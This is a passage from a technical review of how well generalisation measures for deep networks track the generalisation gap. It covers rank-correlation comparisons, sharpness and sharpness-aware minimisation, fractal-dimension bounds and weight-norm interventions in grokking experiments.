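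A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what its title suggests, and that it applies to the network at hand. The Rademacher bound assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source. Whether this holds for CIFAR-10 depends on how people collected and sorted the photographs, and one would have to examine the photographs to check.

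## Large comparisons of measures across trained networks

To test a bound or another generalisation measure, researchers train many networks and check how closely the measure's ranking of them matches their ranking by generalisation gap. Before 2019, most people who proposed a measure checked it on a few networks, often on toy problems. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks, and most later studies either use their method or criticise it.

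They varied seven hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training: learning rate, batch size, width, depth, weight decay, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training). Three values of each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination, repeated the experiment five times, and ran it once more on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

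Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss on the training data reached 0.01. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. Without a common stopping point, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with it generalise better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so any measure that reflected the training loss would have separated them from the other networks.

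### Rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares networks in pairs. A pair agrees if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap. τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing ones, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs agree.

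Four made-up networks show how τ can mislead:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | measure 1, gap 6% | measure 2, gap 5% |
| Wide | measure 3, gap 9% | measure 4, gap 8% |

The four networks form six pairs. Each wide network has a larger measure and a larger gap than each narrow one, so four pairs agree. The two pairs in which both networks have the same width disagree. The pooled correlation is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or +0.33.

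Someone choosing a learning rate needs only the pairs of equal width. For these τ is −1, so choosing by the measure would give the worse learning rate both times. For pairs with the same learning rate and different widths, τ is +1. The pooled τ is positive only because width affects both the measure and the gap more than learning rate does.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ one hyperparameter at a time. For learning rate, for example, they grouped the networks into trios that differ only in learning rate, computed τ within each trio, and averaged over all trios. Their main score, Ψ, is the mean of these averages across the seven hyperparameters. In the example it is 0. They also considered a hypothetical measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. On their networks it would get a pooled τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

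### The best and worst scores

The table gives a selection of results for CIFAR-10. The last column has the lowest of the seven scores that make up Ψ.

| Measure | Pooled τ | Ψ | Lowest single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 (dropout) |
| Bound from worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 | −0.359 (dropout) |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.086 (width) |
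| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.049 (learning rate) |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.119 (dropout) |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 (depth) |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 (dropout) |
| Spectral bound, relative to the starting weights | −0.576 | −0.508 | −0.908 (depth) |
| Bound from relative sharpness and the starting weights | −0.225 | −0.541 | −0.909 (depth) |

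To compute the best measure, a form of sharpness, one changes every weight in proportion to its size, in the most harmful direction, and finds the largest change that keeps the training error at or below 10 per cent. The measure is the inverse of that change, so it is high for networks that tolerate only small changes. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points, which gave a Ψ of 0.487 and a pooled τ of 0.714. The sharpness measure did slightly better than this noisy gap when only one hyperparameter changed, but much worse over all pairs. Networks that differ in only one hyperparameter often have similar gaps, so noise affects their ranking most.

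The worst score also belongs to a measure based on relative sharpness, which puts the same kind of perturbation into a formal PAC-Bayes bound with the starting weights as its reference point. It ranked networks the wrong way round along all seven hyperparameters. The spectral bound, which multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, did the same. Dropout helps explain such failures, since more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased the norms of the weights.

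Deeper networks had smaller gaps, so almost any quantity that grows with the number of layers scores about −0.9 along depth. The plain product of the layers' stretching factors had a pooled τ of −0.559. When Jiang and colleagues took a root of the product to correct for the number of layers, the score along depth changed from −0.909 to +0.909 and the pooled τ rose to +0.102, while the other six scores stayed the same. The sign of the pooled correlation therefore depended on a normalisation that hardly anyone would consider part of a theory.

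### A test for common causes

If a measure and the gap rise together, the measure may affect the gap, or a hyperparameter may affect both. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these cases with a conditional-independence test from research on causal inference. They used mutual information to calculate how much knowing which of two randomly drawn networks has the larger value of the measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. They then recalculated the reduction with one or two hyperparameters of both networks already known, which excludes whatever those hyperparameters reveal about the gap. Dividing the result by the uncertainty left once the hyperparameters are known gives a number between 0 and 1. A measure's score is the lowest value over all choices of up to two hyperparameters. A score of 0 would mean that some choice of hyperparameters accounts for the whole connection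 between the measure and the gap.

The best sharpness measure scored 0.054, about the same as the true gap with 5 points of noise added (0.050). A random number scored less than 0.001. So the sharpness measure carries information that no two hyperparameters account for, but only about 5 per cent of the maximum.

The spectral bound scored 0.056, slightly more, even though it ranks networks in reverse, because the test ignores direction. In the four-network example, the measure always ranks two equally wide networks in the wrong order, yet it gets the full score of 1 because, once the widths are known, it determines which network has the larger gap. To save computing time, Jiang and colleagues controlled for at most two hyperparameters at a time, so the other five could still be common causes. The test also assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some measure, which is a large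 part of what one would like to find out.

### What averages hide

In the example, Ψ is 0, the same as random guessing would get. Averaging hides the fact that the measure is always right about width and always wrong about learning rate. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) makes this its main objection to Jiang and colleagues. It argues for judging a measure by its worst case, because a theory is only as strong as its weakest prediction.

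They trained networks with five learning rates, five depths, five widths and four training set sizes, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They ran each of the resulting 1,000 settings with ten random seeds. They define an environment as a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as two blocks of layers against three. Ten runs of each setting give 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that the measure ranks wrongly, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They gave little or no weight to pairs whose generalisation gaps were too close to distinguish with a test set of 10,000 images. A measure's robust sign-error is its highest sign-error in any environment. The measure in the example has an average sign-error of 0.5 and a robust sign-error of 1.

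Over about 1.6 million comparisons, all 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each ranked every pair wrongly in at least one environment. This is a harsh criterion, since one bad environment is enough to fail. But each setting was run ten times, so the failures are unlikely to be accidents of the random seed. The breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative than the overall result.

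Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, partly because Dziugaite and colleagues divided every measure by the square root of the number of examples. Even so, some measures based on weight norms rose with more data in shallow, narrow networks. Only 328 of 4,000 environments that varied width showed a difference in gap larger than the noise, so there was little to predict, and every measure did badly in some of those 328.

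The two studies got different results for depth. Jiang and colleagues had found several measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 very well, but in the newer experiments no measure did much better than chance on average. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, and that the ranges of the hyperparameters differed. A measure that scores well on one collection of networks evidently may not score well on another, even if the networks are quite similar. Some findings held in both studies, including the poor results of spectral measures and the relatively good average results of the path norm and of measures based on PAC-Bayes and flatness.

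Dziugaite and colleagues recommend using a theory's failures to find the conditions under which it holds, rather than requiring it to hold everywhere. For example, one of the better measures correctly predicted how generalisation changed when networks went from three blocks of layers to four, but not from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

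### Large changes in a measure without a change in test error

The main comparisons in both studies used only order. If a measure rises a millionfold while the gap rises by a tenth of a point, the pair counts as an agreement. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the size of the gap from each measure, and many measures did better in the worst case than a fixed guess. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, examined how much the measures change after small adjustments to training that barely affect test error.

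Zhang and Louis's main example is the path norm, which had a positive score along all seven hyperparameters in the 2019 comparison. To compute it, one multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output and adds up the products. They trained a ResNet-50 on up to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 with no consistent trend. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error was about the same in all three cases.

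The direction of a trend can change too. In another experiment they randomised a growing share of the labels, which makes the test error rise. With Adam, the path norm rose as that share grew at one of the two learning rates they used, and fell at the other. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data. It slowly declined with SGD and kept rising with Adam at the same learning rate.

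The PAC-Bayes bound that scored 0.360 in 2019 is steadier, but it can miss large differences in test error between datasets. Zhang and Louis calculated it for the same architecture on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and got nearly identical values, even though the test errors on the three datasets are far apart and fall at different rates with more data. Jiang and colleagues could not have noticed this, because they computed every score within a single dataset.

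A different PAC-Bayes bound put the three datasets in the right order and followed the slopes of their learning curves. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, which is smaller for harder data. Zhang and Louis estimate this probability with a Gaussian process, which stands in for an infinitely wide network that doesn't learn features, and they had to use two-class versions of the datasets. The probability refers to functions, not to particular weights, so the optimiser cannot affect it and the bound cannot explain why one optimiser works better than another. The bound also cannot explain why trained networks sometimes outperform the Gaussian process.

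Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds that Lotfi and others derived for image classifiers in 2022, which are among the tightest known. Most of the bound came from the compressed networks' error rate on the training data, which was high and rose towards the test error as data were added. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data. Zhang and Louis count this as a failure, but it is not obviously one, since a network that learns the same rule from more examples should not need a longer description. Their stronger point is that a bound can be tight mainly because the compressed network is a poor copy of the original.

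Some researchers would say that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because the choice of optimiser affects which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis agree if the network's predictions change, and object only when a measure changes a lot while the predictions do not. Stability is also not enough to make a measure reliable. Measures that count weights were the most stable by Zhang and Louis's numerical score for instability, but counting weights ranked networks the wrong way round in a 2019 comparison.

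### Corrupted images

The 2019 and 2020 comparisons used test images from the same source as the training images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on two altered versions of the test set, one with common corruptions and one with sequences of gradually changing perturbations. Both versions keep the same classes. The gap here is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images.

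Sharpness measures that had a positive Ψ on clean images mostly kept it on altered images. Other measures, including several that compare a network's confidence with its accuracy, did better on altered images than on clean ones. But this depended on the architecture. On corrupted images, the average Ψ of the confidence measures was 0.355 in one architecture and only 0.044 and 0.092 in the other two. The sign-errors also depended on the hyperparameter. In the network for which Nakai and colleagues show them in detail, many measures predicted the effect of learning rate no better than chance, while a broad set of them predicted the effect of weight decay quite well.

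Nakai and colleagues then asked how useful the measures are for choosing a network. They formed 26 sets of candidates and, using only clean data, picked one network from each set with each measure. They scored each choice by its normalised regret, which is the difference between the chosen network's gap and the smallest gap in the set, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. If the gaps in a set run from 20 to 40 points, picking a network with a gap of 24 gives a regret of 0.2.

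| Method of choice | Mean regret | 95% interval | Choice among the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from relative sharpness and the starting weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |
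| Loss on held-out clean images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% |

The top measure appears, from its name, to be the one that had the lowest Ψ in 2019. It ranked networks in reverse then, but using it here, on other networks and with a different target, led to the best choices.

All the measures in the first three rows are clearly better than chance. It is uncertain whether they are better than holding back some clean images, because the intervals overlap widely and the networks in different sets are not independent. The ranking also applies only to networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit that Nakai and colleagues had not fixed in advance. A small gap does not guarantee high accuracy, since a network with 70 per cent training accuracy and 60 per cent on corrupted images has a smaller gap than one with 100 and 80 per cent.

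### Newer measures of sharpness

Sharpness did best in 2019, but its record on later networks is mixed. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used versions of sharpness that stay the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. They found a clear positive correlation with the generalisation gap for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with particular data augmentations. The correlation disappeared when they compared all their models together, and for vision transformers it was much weaker even among models trained with the same augmentation. They conclude that whether flatter minima generalise better depends on the data, the type of model, and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights.

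Some researchers have responded to such results by combining sharpness with another quantity. PAC-Bayes bounds already include both the size of the weights and the amount of noise the network tolerates, but Jiang and colleagues found that leaving out the size of the weights made little difference to the scores. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the fixed formula for combining the quantities was to blame. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, they tested sharpness and complexity without combining them. They took pairs of networks in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. If neither quantity were related to the gap, this would happen in about half the pairs.

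They paired each of four versions of sharpness with each of four versions of complexity. The table shows the percentage of contradictions for three of the sixteen combinations. Small-scale sharpness is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, adjusted for the size of the weights. Large-scale sharpness is the average rise in training loss when every weight changes at random, typically by half its size. Output size is the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of images. Batch normalisation, which some of the networks lack, rescales each unit's values during training.

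| Networks | Small-scale sharpness, weight norm | Large-scale sharpness, weight norm | Large-scale sharpness, output size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Vision transformer | 39.8 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0 | 40.0 | 31.3 |
| Four architectures together | 65.6 | 29.9 | 2.1 |
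| Several architectures and optimisers together | 64.6 | 27.0 | 6.6 |

How far from the solution one probes the loss mattered far more than whether one uses the sum of the eigenvalues or the largest one. Theorists usually define sharpness as the curvature exactly at the solution, but for most of these networks that measure was close to useless in combination with the weight norm. Output size was the only measure of complexity that still worked well when Cheng and colleagues mixed architectures and optimisers. They do not know why none of the sixteen combinations did well for the WideResNet without batch normalisation.

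Some of the success of output size probably comes from this study's measuring the gap as a difference in loss, not in error rate. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that scores a wrong class 5 higher than the right one has a loss of about 5 on that image. If all its scores double, the loss becomes about 10, while the predictions stay the same and the training loss, already close to zero, hardly changes. Two networks that make identical mistakes can therefore have very different gaps, and the one with the larger outputs has the larger gap almost by definition. The count also leaves out every pair in which one network is less sharp and the other less complex, because the two-factor view makes no prediction for them.

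Other researchers have redefined sharpness itself. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. They take the Hessian for the weights of one layer, divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and define

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − α)) · ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + …),

where α is a positive number other than 1. Four equal eigenvalues have shares of ¼ each and a sharpness of −1.39 for any α. Eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.50 for α = 0.5, which is higher because one direction dominates. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by ten changes nothing.

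Zhang, Sun and Liu varied learning rate, optimiser and weight decay, and compared only networks of the same architecture. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between their measure and the generalisation gap was between 0.59 and 0.78 for single layers and 0.48 for the whole network. The correlation was −0.05 for the sum of the eigenvalues and 0.20 for the best of the older measures. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, the correlation was as high as 0.92 for their measure on single layers and −0.32 for the sum of the eigenvalues.

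These correlations are much higher than any in 2019, but they come from an easier test. Zhang, Sun and Liu chose α separately to give the highest correlation, which makes it a free parameter. They argue that one can predict whether α should be above or below 1 from the shape of a layer's eigenvalue spectrum, and this rule agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. They also tuned a constant for some of the competing measures. The coefficients for ResNet18 are consistent with a sample of only 30 networks, but even in a sample that small an unrelated measure would rarely exceed 0.3, so tuning α can hardly account for values above 0.7. A more serious problem is that the correlations are pooled over three hyperparameters, so a single influential hyperparameter could produce most of the correlation, as with the four networks above. Nobody has yet tested Rényi sharpness in a worst-case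 comparison across widths, depths and datasets.

### Correlation and cause

Even a measure that passed every such comparison might have no effect on generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a classical method that separates two classes with a linear rule. Among the rules that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, it picks the one with the shortest vector of weights. A valid bound on its test error grows with the length of this vector, and the bound may well track the error across many datasets, because the length reflects how far apart the classes lie in the data. But multiplying the finished weights by ten makes the vector longer without changing any prediction, so the error stays the same.

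The four made-up networks show how little their correlations reveal about cause. Suppose that each unit of the measure adds b points to the gap, and that learning rate and width can also affect the gap directly. Going from the low to the high learning rate raised the measure by 1 and lowered the gap by 1 point. Going from narrow to wide raised the measure by 2 and the gap by 3 points. Many values of b fit these facts:

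| Effect of one unit of the measure (b) | Direct effect of the higher learning rate | Direct effect of greater width |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | +3 |
| −1 | 0 | +5 |

Each row reproduces all four gaps exactly. The measure could increase the gap, reduce it or have no effect on it, and training more networks with the same two learning rates and widths would not show which.

The four gaps do refute the claim that the gap depends on the measure alone. If it did, both direct effects would be zero, and b would have to be −1 to fit the learning rate and +1.5 to fit the width. By the same reasoning, the worst-case results of 2020 rule out each of the 24 measures as a complete explanation of the gaps in those networks, though sharpness or any of the others could still be one cause among several. Finding b requires changing the measure by some other means while keeping the learning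 rate and the width fixed.

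## Experiments that change the measured quantity

In an intervention, researchers change the measure directly while keeping the data, architecture and hyperparameters the same, then check whether the test loss also changes. If it does, a difference in hyperparameters cannot have caused both changes.

All these measures are functions of the same weights, so changing one usually changes others. Stronger weight decay, for example, makes the weights smaller, but it also tends to raise the training loss, makes each step larger relative to the weights, and can alter the features the network learns. If the test loss then falls, any of these changes could be responsible.

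### Changing sharpness but not the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, found a way to change sharpness without changing the test loss. The smallest example is a network with weights w₁ and w₂, input 1, output w₂w₁ and target 1. With the loss ½(1 − w₂w₁)², every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum. At these minima, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), and its larger eigenvalue, the sharpness, is w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

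If we let the input x vary and put a ReLU unit between the weights, the output becomes w₂·max(0, w₁x). With either pair of weights, this equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The two networks therefore compute the same function and have the same test loss on any data, although one is fifty times as sharp as the other.

Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima with arbitrarily large sharpness. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Defining flatness as the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not solve the problem. In the example, the weights that give an output between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip along the curve w₂w₁ = 1. The strip has infinite area, so all the minima are equally flat by this definition.

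The argument refutes the idea that sharpness alone determines test loss, but not weaker claims. Equivalent networks are not all equally likely to result from training. For instance, gradient descent with a learning rate above 0.02 cannot settle at (10, 0.1), though it can at (1, 1). Rescaling also cannot bring the sharpness below 2, because w₁² + w₂² is at least 2 whenever the product is 1. The example shows that a sharp network can generalise well, but it does not show that a flat one can generalise badly. Dinh and colleagues show that describing the weights in different coordinates can make any minimum flat, but gradient descent in those coordinates would be a different training method.

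### Scale-invariant sharpness

One remedy is to change each weight in proportion to its size, as *ASAM* (2021) does in its definition of adaptive sharpness. If the two weights start at any minimum and change by fractions s₁ and s₂, the output becomes (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂), or about 1 + s₁ + s₂. The loss is then about ½(s₁ + s₂)², which has a curvature of 2 everywhere on the curve, including at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

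This does not remove every symmetry. In a transformer's attention layers, the scores that decide how much one token influences another depend on the product of two matrices. One can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the product. This mixes weights as well as rescaling them. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) credits da Silva and colleagues with versions of sharpness that correct for this. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats networks related by such symmetries as a single point before measuring flatness, and proves links between the resulting measure and generalisation.

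Invariance also doesn't determine which version of sharpness to use. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* shows this with a linear rule in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. When the inputs are suitably prepared and the changes to the weights are suitably scaled, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value.

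| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The average-case measure favours the rule that uses one input, while the worst-case measure favours the rule that uses all four. Which measure predicts generalisation better depends on how many inputs matter in the data, and measuring curvature alone cannot show how many do.

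### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flat minima generalise better, training that seeks them should lower the test loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, tried this with a method now known as SAM. They started from a bound that limits test loss by the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. SAM approximately minimises that highest loss. Each step is

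θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ·∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖).

The method computes the gradient, moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and then uses this second gradient to take a step from the original weights. Each step therefore takes about twice as much computation as usual. To compensate, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training on CIFAR run for up to twice as many passes over the data.

| Dataset and network | Test error without SAM | Test error with SAM |
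|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, ResNet-32 | 73.8% | 22.1% |

In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. The experiment changed the training method, which can affect the network in other ways too, so it doesn't show that the lower sharpness caused the lower error.

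In the two-weight network, SAM reduces sharpness without any benefit, because the function stays practically the same. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so it cannot balance an unbalanced pair of weights. SAM steadily shrinks this difference, so weights near (10, 0.1) drift towards (1, 1) and the sharpness falls from about 100 to about 2.

Two of Foret and colleagues' own results also fit poorly with the sharpness explanation. They left out part of the exact gradient of the SAM objective to save time, and when they put it back, performance got worse. They also found that SAM works better when it computes the uphill move separately for small groups of examples, although the bound concerns the loss on the whole training set.

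Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied a task in which they could identify the flattest solutions. Each input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and all their networks had two layers of weights.

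| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units without biases | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU units with biases | No | No |
| With biases and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, given a suitable training set | Yes |
| With biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The first two rows differ because biases let a unit respond to only one training example. A network with one such unit per example memorises the training set. Wen and colleagues proved that this network can be as flat as any solution and still be wrong on every new input. Another, equally flat solution makes no mistakes. With layer normalisation (which rescales the units' values separately for each input), some of the flattest solutions also fail to generalise, yet SAM finds one that does. Something besides sharpness must determine which of these solutions SAM finds,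 and Wen and colleagues do not know what.

Later work has weakened the link further. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can generalise poorly even on smooth convex problems, which are among the easiest in optimisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that on CIFAR, SAM often increased three measures of sharpness, and the sharper networks tended to perform better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) still found that flatter minima usually do better when the training data stay the same, and that SAM gave modest gains along with flatter minima. However, flatness did not explain the benefit of more data. SAM lowers test error on many tasks, but lower sharpness is at most part of the reason.

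### The fractal dimension of training

SGD keeps moving the weights even after training has converged. Several theorists have proved bounds on the generalisation gap that grow with the fractal dimension of the path the weights take. To estimate this dimension, one picks n points on the path and joins them with the shortest tree of straight lines. The tree's total length hardly changes with n if the points lie along a line segment, but grows as √n if they fill a square. When the length grows as n^m, the dimension is 1/(1 − m), which gives 1 for the segment and 2 for the square.

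*Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) reported that the intrinsic dimension of a network's training trajectory correlates with the generalisation gap. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) introduced a version of this dimension that measures the distance between two sets of weights by how much their losses differ on the training examples.

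In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested both versions on networks trained with six learning rates and six batch sizes. For a seven-layer network on MNIST, the rank correlation with the gap was 0.78 for ordinary distance and 0.88 for the loss-based version. But the learning rate divided by the batch size, which is known before training starts, had a correlation of −0.98 with the gap.

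Tan and colleagues therefore fixed the batch size and controlled statistically for the learning rate. For a five-layer network on MNIST, the version with ordinary distance then had a significant correlation at only one of six batch sizes. For the seven-layer network, the loss-based version's correlation remained significant at all six. On a dataset of house prices, though, the loss-based correlation was 0.67 overall but −0.82 at the largest batch size after controlling for the learning rate.

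They then changed generalisation by first training the networks on random labels, as Liu and colleagues had done. This made the gaps larger, so the dimension should have been higher. It was higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but lower for the five-layer network on MNIST and for another convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Both versions of the dimension also failed to follow the gap when network width changed.

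These results do not contradict the theorems, whose bounds also include a term for how much information the path carries about the training data. Tan and colleagues suspect that this term sometimes outweighs the dimension, but it is unclear whether anyone can estimate it. Without an estimate, nobody can tell in advance when the dimension should track the gap.

### Grokking

Small arithmetic tasks allow cleaner interventions. In 2021, Power and colleagues discovered grokking in such tasks: test performance suddenly improves long after the network has fitted its training data. A typical task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on some of them and has to predict the answers for the rest.

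Nanda and colleagues found that the network eventually learns to represent the numbers as angles and add the angles using trigonometric identities. Training accuracy is already perfect before the change, so researchers can compare memorisation and generalisation in the same network on the same data.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest that two mechanisms, or circuits, compete inside the network. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Both can get the training set right, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally high scores for the right answers with smaller weights. It also takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first, and weight decay then gradually shifts weight to the general circuit. In a simulation with two hard-coded circuits, grokking disappeared when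 Varma and colleagues made the general circuit less efficient or let both circuits learn equally fast.

The account also implies a critical amount of training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising requires one unit of squared weight per ten examples and the general rule always requires 150 units. The rule then requires less squared weight than memorising only when there are more than 1,500 examples. Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so the threshold stays at 1,500.

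Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this:

- *Efficiency.* Memorising should need larger weights as the training set grows, and the general rule should not. They confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels with networks that had learned the rule.
- *Ungrokking.* A network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough part of the data. Test accuracy did fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero around a critical size.
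- *Weight decay.* The accuracy after ungrokking should not depend on how strong the weight decay is. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- *Semi-grokking.* Close to the critical size, the two circuits might end up sharing control, with middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed this, and one of them ended at 83 per cent.

As far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported ungrokking or semi-grokking before. Ungrokking is the stronger evidence, because the account allowed semi-grokking but did not require it. The ungrokking experiment is also simple, since it only removes training examples. But the account is incomplete, because grokking can also occur without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suppose that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias towards efficient circuits.

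### Holding the weight norm fixed

A rival explanation is that networks generalise once their weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, has fallen to a critical value. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) first reports results that seem to support this. In a small network learning addition modulo 59, grokking occurred at a norm of about 55, and this norm varied by only 1 to 2 per cent when the amount of training data changed. With stronger weight decay, varying the learning rate over a tenfold range changed the time to grokking by a factor of seven but hardly changed the norm.

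They then held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling all the weights after every step, starting when the network had memorised its data but not yet generalised. They ran each condition with 16 different random seeds. The table gives the median number of steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent.

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
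| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm, so they do not have to reach a threshold norm. Over most of the range, however, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the time grokking took. At the lower learning rate, none of the networks held at a norm of 71.0 generalised within 20,000 steps. Truong and colleagues had concluded from an earlier, shorter experiment that a high norm prevents grokking.

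Weight decay cannot explain the slowdown, because it shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and rescaling enlarges them again. The results also count against a simple version of Lyle and colleagues' explanation, that what matters is the size of each step relative to the weights. The relative step is about five times larger in the bottom right cell of the table than in the top left one, but grokking took eleven times as long there.

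The intervention has to last. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue normally, the norm drifted back and the time to grokking changed by no more than about 15 per cent. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compared untouched transformers with two altered groups. In one group, the experimenters reset two of the eight attention heads partway through training, and the networks still generalised. In the other, they cut the weight norm once, which had no significant effect on how the heads developed. Because they made the cut only once, this second result is weak evidence about what a lasting change would do.

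The effect of the norm also depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, the time to grokking grew about twice as steeply with the norm. With layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect, because the normalisation largely cancels changes in scale. On sparse parity, which does not involve adding angles, the slowdown at high norms only partly reappeared.

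### Which explanations of grokking remain

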